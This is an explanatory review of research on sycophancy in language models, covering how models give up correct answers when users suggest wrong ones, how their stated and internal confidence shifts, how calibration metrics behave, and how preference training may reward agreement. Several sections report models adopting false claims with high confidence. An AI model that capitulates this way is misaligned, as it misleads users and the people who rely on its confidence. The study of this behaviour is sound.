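# Fine-tuning language models to keep their stated confidence calibrated when a user suggests a wrong answer

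## What does it mean for a model's confidence to survive a wrong suggestion?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. It can also state its confidence in an answer, which is an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Both the answer and the confidence can shift when the user proposes an answer first. Fine-tuning is one way to make them more resistant to wrong suggestions. It is further training after a model's main training, using either examples of good output or rewards for producing it. The new behaviour is stored in the model's weights, so the prompt needs no special instruction.

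Take a multiple-choice question: which planet has the shortest day, (A) Jupiter, (B) Saturn, (C) Earth or (D) Mars? A model picks A, which is right, and puts its confidence at 90%. In a fresh conversation the user asks the same question and adds "I think the answer is B". Now the model picks B, again at 90%. It has lost a right answer, and it has attached a high confidence to a wrong one. These are separate faults. Had the model picked B at 35%, the answer would be just as wrong, but the user would have had a warning. Had it stayed with A and dropped to 50%, the answer would have survived and the confidence would not. (A single question settles nothing about the confidence, of course. A model that is right nine times in ten is wrong the tenth time, and the 90% is only at fault if it keeps turning up on answers that are right far less often than that.)

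A model is usually called sycophantic when it moves towards a view because the user holds it, by more than the user's opinion justifies as evidence. Some movement can be reasonable, because a user who is often right gives the model evidence by naming an answer. Researchers use the word "sycophancy" loosely. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that it covered flattery, softened criticism and silence about a false premise as well as agreement with errors. Of the 106 experts it also surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts differed widely over which behaviours count. The form at issue here is capitulation, which means giving up a correct answer after a wrong suggestion or an unsupported objection. It is the most studied form, appearing in 44 of the 70 papers.

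A model that accepts a user's wrong answer may be abandoning a correct one, or it may never have had one. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, separated these cases using hard logic puzzles. They had scripted users push a wrong answer for three turns on eight current models with their reasoning mode switched off. The models ended up endorsing the wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could normally solve, and in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not. Yang and colleagues call the first case a flip and the second deference. Deference lowers accuracy little, if at all, since the model would probably have been wrong anyway, but it can still make the model's confidence less calibrated if the user's agreement makes it surer of a wrong answer.

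### Four ways of reading a model's confidence

An ordinary user sees the model's stated confidence, which is the probability that the model writes in its reply, though in practice it may be a rating. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) asked models to rate their certainty from 1 to 10 and then converted the ratings into probabilities.

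The answer likelihood, which needs no such request, is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its own answer. On a lettered multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the chosen letter. Without fixed options, the probability of being right is spread over many phrasings. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer in different words. For free-form answers, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, average the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and take the exponential, so that long answers don't score low merely for being long. Some developers do not expose token probabilities, so the answer likelihood is not always available.

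Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), a measure of a model's confidence in a proposed answer. They show the model a question and the proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability the model assigns to "true". The proposed answer can come from anywhere, including the user. The models in that study had no way to tell their own answers from ones somebody else had written, which matters when the conversation already contains a suggestion.

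A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers passing through the network as it processes the text), rather than its output, to predict whether the answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the averaged activations of the last layer and left the language model unchanged. A probe that predicts well therefore shows that the activations carry information about correctness, but not that the model uses this information when it states its confidence.

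### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence, so that

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

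Nobody can check that directly with a finite set of answers, so researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

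Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins, $n_m$ the number of answers in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. An ECE of 0 is perfect. The choice of bins affects the result. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, while Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of answers into each of ten bins.

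The ECE also depends heavily on how confidence is measured, so a claim that a model is or is not calibrated means little unless it specifies the measure. Zhang and colleagues gave trivia questions to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Before any pressure from the user, the ECE was 6.4 percentage points for answer likelihood, 22.0 for stated confidence, 22.9 for P(True) and 5.0 for their probe.

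Users also care whether a model's confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which calibration does not measure. This property is called discrimination, or metacognitive sensitivity in psychology. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe someone who puts 100% on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. This person's discrimination is perfect, because a cut-off between the two values separates the right answers from the wrong ones, but their calibration is terrible. Conversely, a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% on every question has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for picking out the 30% of answers that are wrong. The common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher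 confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation, and it does not change if every confidence is raised or lowered by the same amount.

The Brier score combines the two. With $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ for its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it is the mean squared difference:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

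A lower Brier score is better, and reporting 0.5 on everything gives a score of exactly 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the reported probability is the true one, so developers can also use it as a training reward.

### One hundred questions, three models

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and reports the same confidence on all of them. With no suggestion from users, it reports 0.7 and gets 70 right. Users then suggest a wrong answer to every question, and three differently trained versions of the model react differently.

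| Behaviour | Right out of 100 | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 70 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Capitulates, confidence unchanged | 40 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Capitulates, confidence falls to match | 40 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Resists, confidence falls anyway | 70 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The Brier scores follow from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the confidence and $a$ the accuracy. A share $a$ of the answers is right, and each of those contributes $(1-p)^2$. The remaining share, $1-a$, is wrong, and each contributes $p^2$. So

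$$a(1-p)^2 + (1-a)p^2 = p^2 - 2ap + a = (p-a)^2 + a(1-a).$$

The term $(p-a)^2$ is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero when the confidence equals the accuracy. The term $a(1-a)$ depends only on accuracy. For the model that capitulates and keeps its confidence, the sum is 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. When its confidence falls to match its accuracy, only the 0.24 remains. For the model that resists but loses confidence, the sum is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25.

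The last two rows of the table show why resistance and calibration should be measured separately. One model changed 30 right answers to wrong ones, yet it is perfectly calibrated and scores better than a badly underconfident model that kept all of its right answers. Its Brier score is slightly better (0.24 versus 0.25), and its ECE is much better.

The problem is worse at the extremes, because $a(1-a)$ is largest at an accuracy of one half and shrinks towards zero when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A model that gave in on almost every question, got 10 right and reported a confidence of 0.1 would have a Brier score of 0.09, less than half the undisturbed model's score.

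Something close to this happened in an experiment by Sicilia and colleagues, who asked four models to forecast how conversations would turn out, for example whether both sides of a negotiation would end up satisfied. When every suggestion from the user was wrong, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 62% to 17%, and the other three models also became much less accurate. Yet the Brier score for answer likelihood on this task improved from 0.286 to 0.186. Sicilia and colleagues explain that the suggestions made the models wrong so consistently that correctness became easier to predict. The four models' average accuracy fell from about 56% to about 20%, which lowers $a(1-a)$ from 0.25 to 0.16 and accounts for most of the improvement. Some of the rest may come from refitting the conversion from raw likelihood to probability for each mix of right and wrong suggestions, which would not be possible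 in a deployed system, where the share of wrong suggestions is unknown.

They also report a Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to $a(1-a)$ and removes the bonus for being reliably wrong. In the 100-question example, it is −0.38 for the model that capitulates with unchanged confidence and −0.19 for the one that resists and becomes underconfident. But it is 0 both for the undisturbed model and for the model that capitulates and lowers its confidence to match, so it doesn't reflect the 30 lost answers. Measuring that loss requires comparing accuracy with and without the suggestion or, better, calculating the share of originally right answers that the model gave up. If no wrong answer turned into a right one, that share is 30 out of 70, or 43%, for both of the models that capitulate.

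A model that reports the same confidence on every question can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the model with 40 right answers instead reports 0.7 on 50 questions, getting 35 right, and 0.1 on the other 50, getting 5 right. Its accuracy is still 40% and its ECE is still zero, but its Brier score drops from 0.24 to 0.15 and its AUROC rises from 0.5 to about 0.81. The model still gives in to wrong suggestions, but it now reports low confidence on 45 of its 60 wrong answers.

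A model that is highly confident in a right answer can still abandon it when challenged. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) measures confidence as the probability the model assigns to the answer letter it chose. After a challenge, the small open model Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

The meaning of a result also depends on which answer the confidence refers to. In the table, it is always the model's final answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tracked confidence in the option a model chose first, whether or not it kept that option, and compared it with the value Bayes' rule would prescribe given the adviser's stated accuracy. When Google's Gemma 3 12B received opposing advice and could not see its earlier answer, this confidence ended up 0.30 below the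 Bayesian value on average. This is evidence that the model overreacted to disagreement, but it does not show whether confidence in the final answer matched final accuracy, which is what calibration after a suggestion requires.

### Who relies on the number

People cannot easily tell from an answer whether a model has given in to a user's suggestion. Sicilia and colleagues had six graduate students read explanations written by Qwen2 72B, half of them produced after a user suggested a wrong answer, and only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned a suggestion. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2024) found that users overestimate the accuracy of model answers, and that longer explanations raise their trust even when the answers are no better. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between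 perceived and actual accuracy, but this works only if that confidence is itself reliable.

Automated systems use confidence as a threshold. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that should hand the case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Suppose such a system passes answers with a confidence of at least 0.6 and sends the rest to a person. With no suggestions, the model in the example passes all 100 answers, 30 of them wrong. If it gives in to wrong suggestions and its confidence stays at 0.7, all 100 still pass, but 60 are wrong. If its confidence falls to 0.4, no wrong answer gets through, but a person has to check all 100. The model that resists the suggestions but drops to 0.5 also sends all 100 answers to a person, even though 70 of them are right.

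## What happens to confidence when the user suggests a wrong answer?

A wrong suggestion usually lowers a model's accuracy. Two findings about the model's confidence seem to conflict but can both be right, mainly because they use scores that measure different things. Sicilia and colleagues found better Brier scores when users suggested wrong answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that calibration error rose by 10 to 20 percentage points after users pushed back.

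### Fewer right answers, better Brier scores

Sicilia and colleagues put the suggestion in the same message as the question, so the model had not yet committed to an answer. The simulated user proposed an answer and asked for the model's thoughts. The models answered 3,900 questions from two hard benchmarks of reasoning and academic knowledge, and forecast the outcomes of 800 unfinished conversations.

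When every suggestion was wrong, forecasting accuracy fell by 45 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 39 for Mistral 7B, 38 for Mixtral 8x22B and 21 for Qwen2 72B. Accuracy fell almost as much when the user sounded doubtful. Llama lost 49 points when the user claimed to be about 80% sure and 47 or 48 when the user claimed to be only 20% sure. Yet the Brier score improved by 0.10 for answer likelihood and by 0.04 for stated confidence in the published version (0.08 in the preprint).

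The conversion from raw scores to probabilities matters here. Sicilia and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a curve to answers already known to be right or wrong:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha z + \beta$$

Here $z$ is the raw score, such as the log of the answer likelihood, $p$ is the resulting confidence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the fitted numbers. For each mix of right and wrong suggestions, they fitted a new curve to a pool of answers given with and without suggestions, then scored the two groups separately.

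Without suggestions, the Brier score for answer likelihood was 0.286, which is worse than the 0.25 from reporting 0.5 every time. The many wrong answers in the other half of the pool had pulled the curve down, so it underestimated the accuracy of answers given without a suggestion.

A rough calculation shows how much of the improvement this accounts for. The four models averaged 56% accuracy without suggestions and 20% with wrong ones, or about 38% over the whole pool. Suppose a forecaster ignores the questions and reports 0.38 for every answer. Its Brier scores would be

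$$\text{no suggestion: } (0.38-0.56)^2 + 0.56 \times 0.44 \approx 0.28$$

$$\text{wrong suggestion: } (0.38-0.20)^2 + 0.20 \times 0.80 \approx 0.19$$

The preprint's measured scores were 0.27 to 0.29 without suggestions and 0.19 to 0.21 with them. So a forecaster with no information about individual answers would show about the same improvement.

Sicilia and colleagues likewise attribute the improvement to more uniform errors. In their appendix, they add that the raw scores must also remain informative, or the Brier score could get worse. The calculation suggests this condition is unnecessary, since a constant forecast improves too.

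Their other results fit this account. When every suggestion was right, average accuracy rose to 86% and the Brier score for answer likelihood fell from 0.276 to 0.142. When a quarter of the suggestions were right, accuracy was 37%, which is much closer to 50%, and the Brier score improved by only 0.024. In question answering, wrong suggestions lowered average accuracy from about 57% to 43%. Both values are equally far from 50%, so $a(1-a)$ hardly changed, and the Brier score stayed at 0.234.

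Sicilia and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates are generally robust to user suggestions. The Brier scores are weak evidence for that. In a forecasting test that mixed plain, hedged and confident wrong suggestions with no suggestion at all, the rescaled likelihood had a Brier skill score of about 1%, so it added almost nothing to knowing the average accuracy. (Their own method, SyRoUP, which adjusts the curve for the kind of suggestion, reached 6.7%.)

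### Higher calibration error after pushback

Zhang and colleagues asked the model 2,000 questions from each of three datasets, covering trivia, science and real Google searches. After each answer, they replied with one of eight messages picked at random. These ranged from "Are you certain about that?" to an insult, and only one proposed another answer, so the experiment is mostly about objections and only in small part about wrong suggestions.

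For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE of answer likelihood rose from 6.4 to 26.4 percentage points on trivia, from 7.3 to 21.6 on science and from 24.1 to 35.0 on the search questions. The model became overconfident. Its answers also changed from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right. In an average of 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, the answer had changed from right to wrong.

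Across the three datasets and five measures of confidence, the increase averaged 10.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.6 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and 2.9 for Google's Gemma 2 9B. The five measures were raw likelihood, Platt-scaled likelihood, stated confidence, P(True) and self-consistency, which is how often the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly.

A small increase in ECE does not make a confidence measure good, though, because its ECE may already have been high. On the search questions, the ECE of Gemma's stated confidence was 48.1 points before the objection and 47.4 after it.

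Zhang and colleagues also calculated the likelihood of the model's later answers from the original question alone. For Llama, the ECE was then 7.6 points for the first answers and 8.1 for the second. The new answers were therefore not much harder to score than the old ones, and the conversation around them had distorted the likelihood. One plausible reason is that language models give high probability to words that appear earlier in the text, whether the model or the user wrote them.

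### How both results can hold

The Brier score can be split into three parts. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which studies how well language models assess their own performance, uses a version that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. In the notation of the previous section, with $a$ for overall accuracy, it is

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}(\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m)^2 \;-\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}(\mathrm{acc}_m-a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a)$$

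The formula is exact if all answers in a bin have the same confidence. The first sum penalizes miscalibration, and the ECE is the same sum with absolute differences instead of squared ones. The second sum rewards discrimination, because it grows when some bins are much more accurate than others. The last term is the lowest Brier score a constant forecast can reach, and it falls from 0.25 to 0.09 if accuracy falls from 50% to 10%.

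The Brier score can therefore improve while calibration gets worse. Suppose a model reports 0.5 on every question and gets half of them right. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.25. Users then suggest wrong answers, and accuracy falls to 10%. The model lowers its confidence only to 0.35, so its ECE rises to 25 points. But its Brier score improves to 0.0625 + 0.09, or about 0.15, so one would conclude from the Brier score that suggestions help and from the ECE that they do serious damage.

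Readers cannot check directly whether this happened in the two studies, because Sicilia and colleagues do not report ECE, and Zhang and colleagues report Brier scores only for all turns combined.

Refitting also hides some of the damage to calibration. Sicilia and colleagues had already fitted their curve to a pool full of wrong suggestions, which removes much of any general overconfidence before scoring. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored raw confidence. However, Platt scaling alone does not solve the problem, because in Zhang and colleagues' experiment the ECE of Llama's Platt-scaled likelihood still rose from 12.9 to 26.4 points on trivia.

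The studies also differ in whether the user makes the suggestion with the question or after the model has answered. Kumaran and colleagues found that when models can see their earlier answer, they become more confident in it and less likely to change it. They also found that models give too much weight to advice that contradicts their answer, compared with advice that agrees with it. Both effects are less likely when the suggestion comes with the question, because the model has not yet answered.

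The tasks also differ. Even an ideal forecaster can't know how a negotiation will end, and the models followed users more readily in forecasting than in question answering. No study has varied timing, task and scoring one at a time, so their separate effects on calibration are unknown. But the change in accuracy is enough to explain why the Brier score improved.

### Where the probability goes

*PARROT*, a larger comparison by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, shows how raw probabilities change when a suggestion comes with the question. They asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions in 13 subjects, once neutrally and once with a false claim from a supposed expert. On a medical question, for example, the user claimed to be an experienced physician who was confident that a certain wrong option was correct.

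For 16 of the models, they report how the probabilities of the correct option and the imposed option changed. They adjusted these probabilities with a single number, called a temperature. By default, they fitted the temperature only to neutral questions, whereas the curve of Sicilia and colleagues could adapt to the wrong suggestions.

| Model | Accuracy without and with the claim | Right answers given up for the imposed one | Change in probability of correct option | Change in probability of imposed option |
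|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44% → 4% | 92% | −0.33 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 72% → 18% | 74% | −0.51 | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 81% → 50% | 37% | −0.17 | +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 76% → 71% | 7% | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% → 76% | 3% | −0.01 | +0.02 |

The third column is calculated from the counts that Çelebi and colleagues give for each type of response. Their own main measure, the follow rate, is the share of all questions on which the model ends up with the imposed answer, including those on which it had already chosen that wrong answer by itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 "followed" the user on 47 questions, but it had given the same answer to 35 of them without the user's suggestion, and it gave up a right answer on only 7.

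GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 94.8% to the wrong answers it adopted from users and 86.9% to its own correct answers. It followed the user's wrong suggestion on 80% of the questions, so most of its answers were wrong and had a probability close to 1. Filtering answers by a confidence threshold would have kept nearly all of these wrong answers.

PARROT also makes timing a less likely explanation for the conflict between the earlier studies. It gave the suggestion before the model answered, as Sicilia and colleagues did, and the weaker models still became highly confident in wrong answers. The shift is easier to see when nobody refits the probabilities afterwards.

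PARROT doesn't provide a usable figure for calibration itself. Çelebi and colleagues report an "ECE" for separate groups of answers. For questions on which GPT-4 gave the same wrong answer both times, it falls from 0.142 to 0.002 under pressure. But if every answer in a group is wrong, the ECE measured against the truth is the average confidence, which should be high here, so the published number must be measuring something else.

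The strongest models, all from 2025, resisted the false claim well on multiple-choice questions but less well on harder open-ended ones. On 100 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 adopted the false claim 27% of the time and GPT-5 did so 14% of the time, compared with 10% and 4% on the multiple-choice set. Their accuracy hardly fell, so many of these cases were probably questions the models could not answer anyway.

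### Objecting without giving an answer

When a user says "No, it's Saturn", the message contains both an objection and an answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the two. Qwen2.5 7B first answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then replied to the same first answers with different second messages.

| Second message from the user | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
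|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Agrees with the model | 8 | 2 |
| Objects, gives no answer | 71 | 12 |
| Gives a wrong answer, no objection | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| Gives the right answer, no objection | 10 | 57 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 15 | 65 |

(Tran attributes most of the 15 losses in the last row to the automatic matching of answers, not to the model. The first answer was right, and the matching then wrongly counted the second as wrong.)

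Tran's conclusion that the answer string moves the model and the objection does not is true for corrections but not for capitulation. An objection alone corrected 12 wrong answers, while the right answer alone corrected 57. But when the model capitulated, an objection with no answer did nearly as much harm as a wrong answer with no objection. A proposed answer gives the model something to switch to, whereas a bare objection mostly makes it drop the answer it had. The messages used by Zhang and colleagues can therefore do a lot of harm, even though seven of the eight name no answer.

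Oddly, fewer right answers were lost when the user both objected and gave a wrong answer than when the user did only one of these. The exact wording evidently matters a lot, so results from any single script should be interpreted with caution.

### Four measures of the same conversations

Tran also tracked four measures of confidence during the same conversations. The results below cover 195 of the trivia questions, before and after the user objected and proposed a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 59% to 44%.

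| Measure | ECE before, in points | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 49.7 | 37.5 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Answer likelihood | 23.0 | 41.1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 11.8 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 22.0 | 20.3 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The apparent improvement in stated confidence is small. The model was underconfident to begin with, reporting 0.28 on average when 59% of its answers were right. Afterwards it reported 0.10 when 44% were right, so its confidence was still about 0.3 too low, although it separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

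Answer likelihood and the probe got worse in both respects. Tran trained the probe on the model's first answers and then left it unchanged. When the user just asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's estimate that the answer was right rose by 0.32 on average, even on questions it had not been trained on. The probe seemed to respond more to whether the model repeated its answer than to whether the answer was true. This held for Qwen2.5 7B and, less strongly, for Llama 3 8B, but not for the other four models tested this way.

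P(True) was the most stable of the four measures. When the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, P(True) for its current answer fell by an average of 0.85, so it averaged at most about 0.15 afterwards. The model gave the user's answer but, when asked separately, rated it as probably false.

In Tran's conversations, models gave a wrong suggestion very little extra confidence once they had adopted it, possibly because the text still showed that the answer had come from the user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) would have suggested a larger increase. It compares the confidence that models give to an answer when it appears as their own and when it appears as the user's. Some wrong answers got close to zero as the user's and up to 60% as the model's.

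Tran and Zhang and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5 7B on questions from the same trivia dataset, so their results can be compared directly, although their prompts and follow-up messages differed:

| Measure | ECE in Zhang and colleagues, in points | ECE in Tran, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | 24.1 → 33.4 | 23.0 → 41.1 |
| Stated confidence | 43.6 → 58.2 | 49.7 → 37.5 |
| P(True) | 31.4 → 38.3 | 22.0 → 20.3 |

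In both studies, answer likelihood starts at nearly the same ECE and gets much worse, but the results for stated confidence and P(True) differ. Stated confidence looks especially unpredictable. Before running the experiment, Tran predicted that it would rise when a user pushed a wrong answer, but it fell by 0.17. Among the models whose stated confidence Tran could read reliably, only Qwen2.5 7B became less confident after every kind of message, while Microsoft's Phi-4 became more confident after every kind. The table of four measures covers one model, one dataset and one type of message, so the good result for P(True) needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

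Some of the change in confidence may have nothing to do with the suggestion. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tested this by giving models either useful or empty hints. Self-consistency hardly moved after an empty hint and rose by about 10 points after a useful one in a guessing game. The number of turns affected P(True), and stated confidence was unstable. In a similar control in Tran's data, Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence fell by 0.10 when the user only asked it to answer again, more than half of the 0.17 drop after an objection with a wrong answer. Comparing the first answer with the second would attribute the whole drop to the suggestion. The fairer comparison is with a conversation of the same length in which the user suggests nothing.

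## Why do some models' confidence estimates fail more than others'?

A comparison by Çelebi and colleagues showed that models differ greatly in how much a wrong suggestion sways them. Researchers have offered four explanations: training may reward agreement, the model may have been unsure to begin with, it may overrate its own statements, or its stated confidence may form separately from its internal signal of accuracy. All four can be true at once, but the first two mostly explain why a model changes its answer, while the last two explain why it might report high confidence in the new one.

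### Training that rewards agreement

A base model has only learned to predict text. To turn it into a chat model, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on examples of good replies, and then use preference training. In the best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write replies that get a high reward. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the chat model may learn to agree.

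Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They treat RLHF as a search for the highest reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The ideal solution reweights the starting model's replies:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of reply $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes towards reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose that the user has made a false claim and that the starting model agrees with it with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing replies and $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

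$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

So agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When $\beta$ is small, this depends on whether agreeing replies have a higher average reward. When $\beta$ is large, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can be enough to increase agreement.

The effect is small when the starting model rarely agrees, because of the factor $p(1-p)$. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. If that ratio is 3, a model that agreed 50% of the time will agree 75% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only about 3% of the time.

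The reward gap comes from the people who compare replies. Under the usual model of such comparisons, its sign depends on the average log-odds with which they prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one. Suppose people choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where it is dangerously wrong. The log-odds are about 0.41 in each of the nine and −4.6 in the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction, even though the agreeing reply wins most comparisons. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people might lean towards agreement because it seems more supportive or because they share the user's mistake.

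To see how common the gap is, they took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or a challenge, and sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. They then scored the replies with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-reward reply from a larger sample made agreement more frequent on those prompts and rarer on the rest, so the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts.

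The theory is about how often a model agrees, but it also has a consequence for answer likelihood. After such training, the probability of an answer reflects its reward as well as its chance of being right. If a calibrated starting model gave the user's option a probability of 50%, the trained model in the example would give it 75%, although nothing about the option had become more likely to be true. (This is an inference from the formula. Shapira and colleagues did not measure calibration.)

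### Does preference training really cause it?

Evidence from training runs is mixed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, on three sycophancy tests after each stage of their training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine model-test comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On the test closest to capitulation, in which users rebut answers to maths and medical questions, it raised OLMo 3's sycophancy rate from 60.5% to 63.8% and lowered the other two models' rates.

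*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains a model directly on pairs of replies, one marked as better, without a reward model. Most of the increase came from pairs in which a stronger model wrote the preferred reply and a weaker one wrote the rejected reply. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies the same increase with a test in which the user rejects the model's answer to a factual question and tells it to acknowledge the mistake. Removing the 30,000 pairs that a probe rated most sycophantic reduced the behaviour only slightly. The increase more likely came from the stronger model, Qwen3 32B, which was over ten times as sycophantic as the weaker one, Qwen3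 0.6B. OLMo 3 may have learned to agree from replies with no visible flattery, rather than from people rewarding agreement.

Separating suggestions that come with the question from objections that come after the answer resolves part of the conflict. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately on 13 checkpoints from five model lineages in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Every base model moved towards a claim in the prompt, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When a user simply objected, base models mostly kept their answer, and every later checkpoint dropped it more often than its base model did. Pretraining therefore seems to account for following suggestions, and later training for giving in to objections, although Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that base models also gave in often when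 the rebuttals escalated to justifications and citations.

### Does rewarding agreement damage calibration?

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether rewarding a model for agreeing with wrong answers worsens its calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging. Confident wording earned up to 0.5 more. After 750 training steps, the model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and Sahoo used answer likelihood as its confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the untrained model, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Accuracy also barely changed (54.9% versus 55.6%).

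"Collapse" is therefore too strong a word for the result. When Sahoo recalibrated the models by refitting their probabilities on a separate set of questions, the trained model's ECE fell to 0.042 and the untrained model's fell to 0.060.

But the experiment is also only weak evidence that agreement rewards are harmless. The test questions contained no suggestions, so it shows only that the training did little damage to ordinary answers. It did not measure stated confidence, which a reward for confident wording would be most likely to affect. Qwen3 8B was also hard to train toward agreement, since before training it had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo thinks a stronger training signal would probably have had a larger effect.

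Post-training as a whole clearly harms calibration, but by very different amounts in different models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions that included no suggested answer. They tested each tuned version with both a plain prompt and the chat format that users normally get. The table gives the ECE in percentage points, calculated over the probabilities of all four options.

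| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

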